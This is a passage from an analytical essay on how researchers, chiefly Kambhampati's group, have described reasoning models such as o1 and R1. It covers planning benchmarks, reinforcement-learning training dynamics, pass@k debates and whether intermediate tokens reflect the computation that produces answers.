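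Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On The Planning Abilities of OpenAI’s o1 Models*, found similarly mixed results in other planning domains. o1-preview was better than GPT-4 at respecting the constraints of tasks such as Barman, in which a robot mixes drinks. But it added unnecessary actions to its plans and generalized poorly in spatially complex domains such as Termes, where robots build structures out of blocks. The researchers compared both models on the same three qualities (whether a plan works, how efficient it is and how well the planning ability generalizes) without needing a new category.

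### The guess that o1 worked like AlphaGo

Better scores don't by themselves make a new kind of system. The group's case for one rested on a guess about what happened inside o1, which OpenAI had kept secret. In a footnote to the September paper, Valmeekam and colleagues suggested that o1 might resemble AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used neural networks to suggest promising moves and to evaluate positions, and before each move it searched through possible continuations of the game. In o1, they supposed, whole chains of thought took the place of moves. Put together from the footnote and the main text, the guess went roughly like this:

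1. OpenAI starts with an ordinary language model, probably a modified GPT-4o.
2. An extra phase of reinforcement learning, on a huge number of synthetic problems, estimates the "q-value" of different chains of thought. The q-value of a move is the reward a player can expect in the end after making it.
3. Given a new problem, the system generates candidate chains and may follow some of them further, which AlphaGo's designers called a rollout, to improve the estimates.
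4. It selects a chain and answers, after more or less of this work depending on the problem.

Valmeekam and colleagues labelled this as speculation. In an appendix to the October preprint, they named the imagined system "GPTGo" and cited the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. The puzzle fits because a developer can add a search procedure, a value estimate and a selection rule to a language model one at a time, and at some point it becomes odd to call the result a language model.

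If the guess had been right, there would have been a principled reason to treat reasoning models as a separate class. GPTGo would perform at answer time the search that, according to the original argument, language models lack. The language model would supply the moves, much as it supplies draft plans in LLM-Modulo. GPTGo's success would therefore have supported the original argument that a language model fails alone but succeeds once someone builds a search around it. The guess was also falsifiable, unlike the retreat to "approximate retrieval alone".

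The results OpenAI published on the day it released o1 were already some evidence against the idea that the model's improvement came from a hidden search at answer time. On the 2024 AIME, the American mathematics competition, GPT-4o averaged 12% and o1 averaged 74% with a single attempt per problem. The o1 score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Choosing among many attempts is a simple form of search at answer time, and most of the improvement over GPT-4o was there without it. Each single attempt could still have included a hidden search, but one is less necessary to explain the improvement.

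The critics were not the only ones who suspected that o1 used search. That September, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects published *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*, which described o1 as the first product to search over text on a large scale but acknowledged that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether several models worked together to produce an answer. An OpenAI representative had told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", but Lambert thought this might not be the whole story. By December he had changed his mind. *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, also in Interconnects, describes o1 as just one long chain of thought and blames OpenAI's communication around the launch for making people think otherwise.

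### A reasoning model without the search

DeepSeek settled much of this in January 2025 by publishing R1, a model with no separate search machinery. *DeepSeek-R1* describes using reinforcement learning to change the parameters of an ordinary language model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without changing its architecture. The finished model produces its intermediate tokens and its answer as a single sequence, one token at a time. No separate program generates alternatives, scores them and picks one. When R1 writes "wait" and tries a different approach, it adds more text after the failed attempt, whereas a search program would go back to a saved state and continue from there.

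Kambhampati and colleagues report that R1 solved 97% of the Blocksworld problems and 42.6% of the disguised ones. On the disguised problems, it scored ten percentage points below o1-preview but about ten times as high as the best ordinary language model. OpenAI might still have used some kind of search in o1, which might explain the ten-point gap. But R1 had most of what had set o1 apart from its predecessors, and it generated text just as they did.

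DeepSeek also passed the gains on to smaller models through distillation, in which developers train a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. The weaker model learns to predict that text as it would any other. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the distilled models reasoned better than the instruction-tuned versions of the same small models. This result makes it harder to argue that reasoning models differ in kind from language models, because developers can give a language model a good part of R1's ability by training it on R1's text. Training it on transcripts of AlphaGo's games would not give it AlphaGo's search procedure.

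One part of the researchers' guess, the extra phase of reinforcement learning, was correct, but the procedure was simpler than they had imagined. DeepSeek's procedure compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts, rather than learning a q-value for each chain of thought. In *Position*, Kambhampati and colleagues describe this as close to supervised fine-tuning on a filtered set of the model's own outputs. On that description, a reasoning model differs from a vanilla one mainly in the text that developers reinforce.

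### From "fundamentally different" to an open question

In September 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues wrote that, whatever the details, o1 was clearly "fundamentally different in nature from previous LLMs". Seven months later, in *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati and colleagues compared the two classes and found that R1-type models mostly lacked the differences they had expected. The architecture is the same, the output still comes token by token, and ordinary fine-tuning can transfer the gains. They also found that these models do not adapt the amount of computation to the difficulty of the problem.

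Adaptive computation had been part of the case for treating reasoning models as a new class. In the September paper, the critics called for measuring efficiency because reasoning models, unlike vanilla ones, "adaptively vary their time taken and dollar cost per instance". They found that o1-preview used more hidden tokens on disguised problems that required longer plans. But in the same experiment, o1-preview took an average of 40 seconds on a plain problem, 83 on a disguised one and 111 with random strings, while Fast Downward's time did not change. Much of the extra time therefore had nothing to do with how hard the problem was for a planner. Reasoning models do write more for some inputs than for others, but the critics came to deny that the amount reflects the difficulty of the problem itself.

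The April paper is also more careful about mechanism, and leaves open whether reasoning models are still retrieving. This matters more than the points about architecture, because the contrast between retrievers and reasoners originally defined the two classes.

The group revised its o1 study over the same months. Valmeekam's website lists *Planning in Strawberry Fields* as a version of the article that a journal accepted in March 2025. The preprint's title referred to evaluating and improving the planning of "LRM o1". The published version is titled *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities of the Reasoning Model o1* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025). Its title drops the label "LRM", but its abstract keeps the label, still attributes it to OpenAI, and applies it to R1, which the group had also tested by then.

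The argument also changed between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, Valmeekam and colleagues had already objected to o1's cost and said that a cheaper model combined with a verifier might do as well in some cases. This became their main point in the journal abstract, where they call accuracy on its own "misleading and incomplete" and report a case study in which "other methods of inference time scaling", meaning other ways of spending more computation on each answer, did just as well for the same price. The word "other" makes o1 one of these methods, to be compared with the rest by price, which would be odd if it were a different kind of system.

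Researchers with no stake in the earlier debate about planning had already treated reasoning models as a separate class. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, published by Microsoft in March 2025, describes o1 as a model "fine-tuned for inference-time scaling". It compares such models with conventional ones like GPT-4o on eight kinds of task, using repeated attempts made either independently or in sequence with feedback.

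Kambhampati and colleagues had created the class of large reasoning models (LRMs) to separate o1 from language models. By 2026 their terminology had moved most of the way back, and the class had become a subclass of language models. *Position* describes R1 and its relatives as "transformer-based large language models" given further training (a transformer is the usual neural-network design for text). It puts "so-called" before "reasoning models" and mentions LRM as a name people sometimes use.

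### Models near the boundary

A subclass can still be useful if one can tell which systems belong to it. The two obvious criteria are how developers trained a model and whether it writes intermediate tokens before answering. R1 meets both, and GPT-4 meets neither when it answers immediately, but other cases are harder to classify.

| Model | Rewarded in training for correct answers to checkable problems | Writes working before its answer |
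|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes |
| Reasoning model with its thinking switched off | Yes | No |
| Small model fine-tuned on R1's outputs | No | Yes |
| Vanilla model that writes long scratch work | No | Yes |
| Vanilla model that answers at once | No | No |

Some developers sell models whose thinking the user can switch off. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was an early example. The parameters are the same in both settings, so if intermediate tokens define the class, the model belongs to it only when thinking is on, and the class consists of ways of using a model. If training defines the class, the model belongs in both settings, even when it answers as quickly as GPT-4 did. Researchers could give such a model the disguised Blocksworld problems with its thinking off. If it falls to the level of the vanilla models, the intermediate tokens are essential at answer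 time. If it doesn't, the training has changed what the model can do without them.

A model that writes out its working before answering is not necessarily a reasoning model. Kambhampati and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which may do this but isn't called one. They had also prompted GPT-4 to keep track of the facts after every action, and it still solved only 9% of the disguised problems, so writing down steps is evidently not enough to produce results like o1's.

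A distilled model has the same entries in the table as a vanilla model that writes scratch work, but most people would call only the distilled model a reasoning model. The two differ in the text they were trained on, and *Position* offers a criterion that captures this difference. Ordinary fine-tuning uses pairs of a problem and a solution, while reasoning models are trained on triples of a problem, some intermediate tokens and a solution. R1 was trained on triples it generated itself, and the distilled models were trained on R1's triples. GPT-3 doesn't count as a reasoning model by this criterion, because the group's early tests fine-tuned it on pairs of Blocksworld problems and solutions.

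This boundary is usable and doesn't depend on how well a model performs, but it has two consequences that the critics might not welcome. First, the class is older than o1, because Kambhampati and colleagues count models such as Searchformer, which was trained on records of a search algorithm's steps, as examples of training on intermediate tokens. In April 2024, Kambhampati saw little reason to expect that kind of training to generalize. Second, the boundary is likely to blur. The web now contains a lot of text written by reasoning models, so a new "vanilla" model will have been trained on many such triples before anyone fine-tunes it.

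### A concession, and a label in search of a boundary

In their reformulation, the skeptics give up the first of the five commitments, (a), that obfuscated problems stay out of reach, except as a description of the vanilla models tested up to September 2024. Commitment (b), about larger problems, was weakened less, because o1-preview solved some problems much longer than those in the original set but failed on most of the rest.

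For the first few months, treating reasoning models as a separate class also meant accepting a hypothesis about what o1 did at answer time. R1 then removed the main reason for believing that hypothesis. The group had been guessing about a secret system, and it changed its description once it could examine an open one. Without the hypothesis, however, the distinction between retrievers and reasoners has little to support it except the scores. If the evidence that o1 reasons is that it solves disguised problems, then calling it a reasoner doesn't explain why it solves them. The pattern in o1-mini's results is a better clue than a high score would be, but it indicates how much a model depends on familiar words, and membership in a class defined by that would be a matter of degree.

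Defining the class by its training avoids circularity but weakens the older argument. R1 has the same architecture as the language model from which DeepSeek built it, and generates text in the same way. If R1 can solve disguised problems that models like its base model could not, then the failures of 2022 to 2024 were due to what developers had trained those models to do, not to producing answers token by token.

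## Reasoning compiled into retrieval

R1 has the same design as the language model DeepSeek built it from, so its new abilities must come from the extra training. In April 2025, the critics Kambhampati, Stechly and colleagues described that training as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval" in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, the paper that became *Position*.

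A person learning Blocksworld illustrates the phrase. She proposes to pick up the orange block, and a referee objects that the blue one is on top of it. At first she can't reach a working plan without the referee. After a few hundred objections she stops proposing to lift covered blocks, and most of her plans pass on the first try because her guesses now reflect the referee's rules. Kambhampati and colleagues credit the idea to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who held that intelligence is a matter of moving the test in a generate-and-test procedure into the generator.

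### The loop and its update rule

DeepSeek used this loop for R1. The model writes *k* attempts at a problem, a verifier (VAL for Blocksworld problems) accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the accepted attempts more probable. The critics' account depends on repeating this with harder problems that the model could not solve before.

Write *x* for the problem and π(yᵢ | x) for the probability that the model gives to attempt yᵢ. In its simplest form, the change in the parameters is proportional to

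A₁ ∇log π(y₁ | x) + A₂ ∇log π(y₂ | x) + … + Aₖ ∇log π(yₖ | x)

Here ∇log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make attempt *i* more probable, and Aᵢ is the weight that attempt receives. If accepted attempts get a weight of 1 and rejected attempts get 0, the update is the same as ordinary next-token training on the accepted attempts. This is why the critics see little difference between this kind of reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on filtered outputs. An important difference is that DeepSeek's advantages also give rejected attempts a negative weight.

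The critics call this "train time LLM-Modulo". In LLM-Modulo, a verifier checks the model's output before it reaches the user, whereas here it checks the output before the model's next round of training. The label is fair, since the 2024 proposal had already suggested training the model on plans that passed the verifier. The new arrangement no longer guarantees a correct plan, because training changes only the odds of getting one. Kambhampati and colleagues add that DeepSeek used verifiers again when it prepared R1's outputs for training smaller models, so those models also learn from the verifiers' signal.

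Some problems can grow without limit, such as multiplying longer and longer numbers, and a model trained on examples of one size soon guesses badly at larger ones. The critics argue that each round of training raises the size up to which the model guesses well, a limit they call the inference horizon. A model with a long horizon may appear to have learned a general method, but unlike a correct multiplication program, it will become unreliable on large enough problems.

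### Why the model must already succeed sometimes

Kambhampati and colleagues require that the starting model be able to produce at least one correct solution in *k* attempts, because a problem on which every attempt fails adds nothing to the update. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 64 attempts |
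|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.6% |

With 64 attempts per round, a problem that the model solves once in a hundred tries therefore provides a signal in about half of the rounds. A problem that it solves once in ten thousand tries provides a signal in only about one round in 157, and most of the computing power spent on it is wasted.

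This arithmetic leads to progress in stages. A model that gets each step of a plan right 80% of the time completes a 20-step plan in about 1.2% of attempts, so 64 attempts have a 52% chance of including a success. For a 40-step plan, the success rate is 0.013%, and 64 attempts have only a 0.8% chance of including a success. At first, the model therefore learns almost entirely from the shorter problems. If this training raises its accuracy per step to 95%, it completes 40-step plans in 13% of attempts and can learn from problems that were previously useless for training.

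The example works only if what the model learns on 20-step plans also helps with 40-step ones. If training only stored the accepted answers, the longer problems would stay as hard as before and the horizon would never move. The compilation account therefore depends on some transfer from smaller problems to larger ones, and in 2024 the group had doubted that written-out steps could provide it.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, worked out when this relay succeeds. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is the usual name for the training loop above.) They analysed a very simple transformer that already performed each single step perfectly and only had to learn to chain the steps. Beyond a certain length, the training signal at the start is exponentially small. With a mixture of lengths, the easier problems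 bring slightly harder ones within reach, as long as the gaps between neighbouring lengths are not too large. If the gaps are large, progress stops for a long time and then jumps. They observed both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers of various lengths, which is the critics' own example of a problem that can grow without limit.

The shape of a solution, as well as its length, affects the order in which a model learns to solve problems. Countdown works like the Game of 24, except that the target and the count of starting numbers can vary. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) tracked the shape of the expressions a model produced for Countdown during reinforcement learning. The model learned expressions that split the work evenly between two halves before it learned long, lopsided ones. It also solved problems with more numbers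 than those in its training set, and used expression shapes that were new to it. So the horizon can lie some way beyond the largest training problem, and a useful theory of it would have to specify how far.

### Stored answers, compiled search and search in the open

Arguments about whether these models "search" or "retrieve" often run together four different things.

| | Where the search happens | What the system does with a new problem | Example |
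|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Someone else did it earlier | Fails, unless an old answer happens to fit | A plan copied from the training text |
| Compiled or amortized search | In training | Answers without searching again, up to some size | A chess master's instant choice of move |
| Search written out in intermediate tokens | In the model's own output | Tries alternatives in text and abandons some | Stream of Search, Searchformer |
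| Search by an outside program | In separate software | Runs the search afresh | Fast Downward; a model in an LLM-Modulo loop |

The Arizona group uses the term "compiling", and its April 2025 work applies "amortized" only to training costs. Elsewhere in machine learning, "amortized inference" is a common name for training a network to produce directly what would otherwise take a fresh calculation for every case. The two terms describe much the same trade-off, in which developers do a large amount of computation once, in training, so that each later answer requires little.

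Searchformer and Stream of Search are different because the model searches, or at least writes text in the form of a search, each time it gets a problem. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, the developers ran standard search algorithms and recorded the steps. For Searchformer they used A*, which finds short routes by keeping one list of positions still to explore and another of those already explored. They wrote every change to the lists into the training text, followed by the solution. They later reported that the model produced shorter records than A* did and had become "more optimal". The critics object that this treats text length as a measure of the algorithm behind it.

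François Chollet, another prominent skeptic about language models, explained the success of reasoning models in nearly the opposite way. Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test how well a system adapts to new problems, and had long described language models as fetching memorised programs and applying them. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on a held-back set of these puzzles, and 87.5% with far more computing power. Chollet accepted the result as a real advance. He guessed that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while answering, each serving as a program in ordinary language for solving the puzzle, and that some kind of evaluator model guides the search.

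Chollet therefore attributed the new ability to computation at answer time, whereas the Arizona group attributed it to training. If Chollet was right, reducing the computation allowed for each answer should remove most of the gain. If training has instead compiled most of the search into retrieval, the gain should remain, and answers should need less computation as training continues. R1 is evidence against the evaluator in Chollet's account, much as it was against the critics' comparison of o1 with AlphaGo, but it is not evidence against search written out in a single stream of text.

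R1 also fits the compilation account poorly. Compiling a procedure normally shortens it, but R1-Zero's intermediate text grew much longer during training. Kambhampati and colleagues answer that the training method spreads the reward evenly over all the tokens of an attempt, which encourages length for its own sake. That may explain part of the growth. But a model that still writes thousands of tokens before it answers has either compiled only part of the work or is generating mostly useless tokens, and we can't tell which from the word "compiling" alone.

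### Does training add abilities or make them reliable?

Many researchers suspect that the loop creates nothing new, because it can only reinforce attempts that the model produced. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing trained models with their base models, the versions from before reinforcement learning. They used pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct.

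With one attempt, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As attempts rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of the trained version at 128 attempts. In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell steadily. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, which suggests that it could have written them. They concluded that training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach, but also makes it lose a few others. Distillation from a stronger model did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

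This is about as close as the literature comes to directly supporting the critics. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concludes that the current recipe mostly preserves the set of problems a base model can solve and does not expand it.

One objection is that many mathematics problems have short numerical answers, so a model that makes hundreds of attempts may reach the right number by luck after faulty working. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt only if its working is also correct, and on that measure trained models outperform base models for every value of *k*. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the working themselves for the hardest problems in two test sets. In one set, the base model had at least one correct derivation for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. That is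 a small sample, but the same crossover appeared in programming, where a wrong program hardly ever passes all its tests by luck. Lucky answers probably explain some of the base models' lead in mathematics but little of it in programming.

A more basic difficulty is that pass@*k* can count a problem as solved even if the model almost never solves it. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. If training raises its success rate from 0.1% to 90%, pass@1,024 rises only from 64% to nearly 100%. But if a larger task consists of ten such problems, the base model will complete it about once in 10³⁰ attempts and the trained model about a third of the time. For most purposes, the trained model can do something the base model can't, even though training only made it more reliable at each part. The dispute over whether training adds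 new abilities or makes old ones more reliable is therefore partly about how large a task to count as one ability.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, sorted reasoning models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step per model, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made the base model take that kind of step. They then had the base model write the answers, and used the reasoning model only to decide when to push the base model and in which of these directions.

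For four models trained by reinforcement learning, this hybrid recovered roughly 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model, although it intervened on only about 5 to 12% of tokens. For distilled models it recovered 11%. In the two model pairs where Venhoff and colleagues tried choosing the kind of step at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20 and 28%, so steering alone did not account for the gain. They inferred that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, whereas distillation teaches it new ones. However, the base models could already solve a good share of the mathematics problems used in the tests. On one test, the largest base model scored 61%, the hybrid 82% and the trained model 96%. The experiment gives little indication of what happens on problems the base model never solves.

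Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, began with problems of that sort. They adapted Manufactoria, a puzzle game in which the player builds a machine that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, and invented a notation for it that could not have appeared in any model's training data. In one family of problems, a model with four billion parameters solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each. Ordinary training, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress, as the formula predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, and after about 100 steps they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the problems, but then its success rate rose sharply until it solved all of them.

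Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, overcame the same barrier with limited help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they identified problems at the limit of what the model could solve, fine-tuned it on the teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Distillation is known to extend the range of problems a model can solve, so the teacher's solutions account for some of the gain, though 20 examples a round is not many.

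*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) probably reports the most informative experiment for the critics' claim, because it shows compilation happening. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on an artificial language with known rewriting rules, such as "ae" may become "c" and "bc" may become "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single given symbol. A model that knows both rules can turn "bae" into "bc" and then into "a". The researchers limited the output length so that the model could not fit every single step of the harder problems. The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning on only the three easier levels, the model reliably solved such problems in 16 attempts.

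It did so by inventing shortcuts, such as going from "bae" to "a" in one step. The reward depended only on the output format and the final symbol, so an illegal shortcut would have received the same reward as a legal one. Yet when Abdulsalam and colleagues checked every step against the rules, they found that the model increasingly used legal shortcuts and reused the ones it had found earlier. They then repeated the experiment by training Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits. It learned to replace "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, although no example had demonstrated that simplification and no training problem had required it. The replacement is correct because "Y xor Y" is always false, and the model applied it properly in 7 of 9 test circuits.

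The starting model could already do every step, so the hardest problems were out of reach partly because of the limit on output length. The model learned to do the same work in less space. This is compilation in a fairly literal sense, and it also produced solutions that the starting model almost never found.

The same experiment counts against the critics' view that reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on accepted attempts are much alike. With the same problems and rewards, fine-tuning improved faster at first but soon levelled off, and many of its shortcuts were illegal. The two methods differ in how they treat rejected attempts. To a first approximation, reinforcement learning strengthens a habit in proportion to the share of successful attempts that contain it minus the share of failed attempts that do. If an illegal shortcut appears in 2 of 4 successes and 9 of 12 failures, the result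 is 0.50 − 0.75 = −0.25, so the shortcut becomes rarer. Fine-tuning discards the failures and copies the shortcut from the two successes.

These results conflict less than their titles suggest. Ordinary training on ordinary mathematics problems seems mostly to make existing abilities reliable. Training with partial credit, a well-graded range of problems or a few worked solutions can also combine steps the base model already had into procedures it almost never produced. Evidence for entirely new strategies is weaker. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of controlled mathematics problems, includes some that require a different approach from the one practised in training, and accuracy on these stayed near zero after reinforcement learning in most settings. Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness. But these experiments used fairly small models and brief training, so they are a poor guide to the limits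 of the leading companies' models.

### What the word "retrieval" rules out

"Compiling" is a well-chosen word, but "compiling into retrieval" is an odd phrase, because a compiled program still computes. A compiler translates a program into instructions that a processor can run faster, not into a list of answers. Such a list would be as infeasible for multiplication as for Blocksworld, since there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers. A system that multiplies most of them correctly must be computing the answers, however quickly it does so.

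The critics can reply that a compiled model has better fragments to combine and selects among them better, since they never meant the retrieval of whole answers. The shortcuts that Abdulsalam and colleagues observed fit this description, because the model retrieved "bae becomes a" as a unit. But that unit is a rule, and the model applied it to a string it had not seen. Most of what people do in arithmetic would also count as retrieval if applying a remembered rule to a new case does.

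Abdulsalam and colleagues liken their shortcuts to the "chunks" that psychologists have studied in chess players since the 1970s. A master recognises a familiar group of pieces as one thing and sees a good move at once, where a beginner has to work through the possibilities. Her years of deliberation have turned into habit. In one sense she has stopped reasoning from ends to means, because she doesn't set out her goal and compare ways of reaching it. But her choice still depends on the goal. If she learns that she now needs only a draw, she will pick a different move in the same position.

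Psychologists use this kind of change to separate habits from purposeful actions in animals. A rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenters then make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, the behaviour has become a habit that no longer depends on its outcome. The equivalent test for a model is to hold the start state fixed, change the goal and see whether the plan changes to suit. Blocksworld already comes close to this, since each problem combines an arrangement of blocks with its own goal, and o1-preview solved nearly all of the small ones. Such a model has compiled more than a fixed response to a familiar situation. Its plans still depend on the goal, though perhaps not on the explicit comparison of alternatives that planning researchers mean by planning.

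Whether this counts as reasoning depends on the definition. In *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, Lawrence and Maasch (2025) define reasoning as selecting and applying rules. The system may learn the rules from data, but it must apply them exactly. By that standard the legal shortcuts qualify, but an illegal rewrite that happens to reach the right symbol doesn't. They call a system that only behaves like a reasoner a "reasoning zombie", and they take no position on whether today's reasoning models are zombies. Their definition is useful here because the term "retrieval" can mean either that a model learned its rules from examples or that it applies them inexactly, and only inexact application counts against calling the process reasoning.

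Kempt and Lavie (2026) take a more generous view in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They argue that a model which imitates thinking aloud, tests the results and tries again is doing a kind of reasoning, and has moved beyond retrieving and recombining information. They concede that it is brittle and lacks common sense. Their argument depends on the written steps working the way they appear to, which the Arizona group denies.

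### A proof that nobody had written

Solutions to open mathematical problems are the hardest cases for any retrieval account, because no earlier text contains the answer. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, which mathematicians had worked on since Paul Erdős posed it in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The model did not retrieve a stored answer, and its training could not have compiled a verifier's approval of this proof, because there was no accepted proof to reinforce.

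Kambhampati discussed the case in July 2026 in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, and called these "wondrous times". He partly attributes the success of current systems to the conventional software that often surrounds the model and checks its output. This explanation fits much recent mathematics. For example, Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao rediscovered or improved solutions to 67 problems using a system in which a program scores the model's proposals, a kind of arrangement the critics have long welcomed. The explanation doesn't seem to fit the unit distance proof. When Quanta asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI whether the model had used outside help, such as the proof checker Lean, he said that it reasons as a human would and that humans don't use Lean when they reason.

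Kambhampati's working hypothesis is still that models that work alone do approximate retrieval. He places them "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, a model takes in enough examples of what steps look like to assemble a plausible result, which someone can then check in mathematics and programming. He thinks that most of the time the model probably hasn't learned the algorithm.

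The stitching account could be right even for research mathematics, since most proofs combine known techniques and a system with an enormous stock of them may find a combination that specialists overlooked. But mathematicians work that way too, so stitching doesn't distinguish the model from a person who reasons. To make the hypothesis testable, one would have to examine how far the proof departs from published arguments, how many intermediate results it needed that nobody had stated before, and how many other open problems the model tried and failed to solve. OpenAI published the proof, which makes the first two checks possible to some extent. But it withheld the model's raw intermediate text and released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot follow in any detail how the model reached the result.

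The proof also poses a difficulty for the inference horizon, though a smaller one than it seems. The horizon concerns the size of problems of one kind, and no one knows how to place the unit distance problem on the same scale as the exercises OpenAI used in training, even though a famous open problem seems far beyond them. Without such a scale, people can always interpret a success as showing that the horizon was further out than they thought.

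### Which predictions carry a risk

The compilation account makes claims that could have turned out false. If the verifier's approval drives the improvement, ordinary training should stall on problems the model never solves, and should work again once partial credit or easier problems are added. Sun's and Cai's experiments support this. Models should also learn easier tasks before harder ones, as happened in Huang's multiplication runs. The group set out the ideas behind these predictions in April 2025, before any of those experiments appeared, which counts in its favour. However, anyone who accepts the update rule should make the same predictions, including people who think the trained model reasons.

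As it stands, the horizon claim says only that there is a limit somewhere, which is also true of people. It would be more distinctive if the critics attached numbers to it. For an open model whose training problems are public, they could state in advance the problem size at which accuracy will fall below, for example, one half, and how far additional training would move that point. The available results suggest that accuracy extends somewhat past the training range. If a model stayed accurate at ten or a hundred times the trained size, given a large enough output limit, that would be strong evidence that it had learned the algorithm.

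Skeptics could keep using the word "retrieval" whatever the results were. The original claim already counted gains from fine-tuning as retrieval, and the stitching account also counts solutions to problems that nobody had solved. The account of training is therefore a substantive revision, but the claim about retrieval is largely a matter of wording.

The history of the label supports that judgement. In September 2024, the group called o1 an approximate reasoner. By July 2026, Kambhampati placed reasoning models nearer to pattern matching. The models had improved greatly over those 22 months, yet the description had moved back towards the one the critics used for GPT-4. That could be right if the description concerns the models' mechanism rather than their scores. But then the critics need a measurement of the mechanism that could show the models to be closer to reasoning, and they have yet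 to propose one.

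## Intermediate tokens that need not mean anything

R1 generated a long passage full of false starts and reversals before giving a four-step plan for a small disguised Blocksworld problem. Kambhampati and colleagues print part of it in *Position* as an example of text that people are tempted to read as thinking. Their third new claim is that people should not read such text that way, because it need not be a record of whatever produces the right answers. The group first tested this claim in May 2025 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

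A correct plan for a disguised problem counted against the critics' earlier claim that language models could not plan, but it doesn't count against their new claim about what the text before the plan shows. The new claim had a precedent in the group's 2024 work, in which worked examples containing mistakes helped models almost as much as correct ones.

The claim is also narrower than the paper's combative title suggests. It covers only the raw intermediate tokens, not the tidied summaries that companies show users, or commands to other programs, which must be in a form those programs can process. The critics do not object to research into how the tokens help the model. They also accept that a passage may happen to mean what it seems to mean, but say that users cannot rely on this when deciding whether to trust an answer.

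### Three claims about one sentence

Suppose a model writes "blue is on orange, so I have to move blue first" and then gives a correct plan for the three-block problem. A skeptic might say any of the following:

- The text is unfaithful. The computation that produced the plan was not the one the sentence describes.
- The text is meaningless. What the sentence says about the blocks has nothing to do with why writing it helped, and a remark about some other blocks would have worked as well.
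- The model does not reason. Nothing in it worked out the plan from the preconditions and effects.

People often infer that a model isn't reasoning because its intermediate tokens are meaningless, but these are separate claims. Kambhampati and colleagues themselves cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued in 1977 that people's explanations of their own thinking are often poor guides to it, and nobody concludes from this that people don't think. If a model's intermediate text contributes nothing, something else must be producing the correct answers. The model might be reasoning in its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each token.

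### Mazes with a checkable record

Nobody can check R1's monologues line by line, because ordinary language is too ambiguous. For *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues therefore trained small models on a task in which every line has an exact meaning. The models had about 380 million parameters and started from random values, so they had no prior knowledge. Each problem was a maze on a 30-by-30 grid, and the answer was a path from start to goal.

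Each answer followed a trace, a record of an A* search like those used to train Searchformer. The line "create 4 7 c3 c5" adds the cell at column 4, row 7 to the list of cells still to explore. The "c3" means the path to that cell took 3 steps, and the "c5" means the goal is at least 5 steps away, measured horizontally and vertically and ignoring walls. A* then picks the listed cell with the lowest sum of these two numbers, which is 8 for this cell, and a "close" line records that it has explored the cell it picked. The search ends when it closes the goal.

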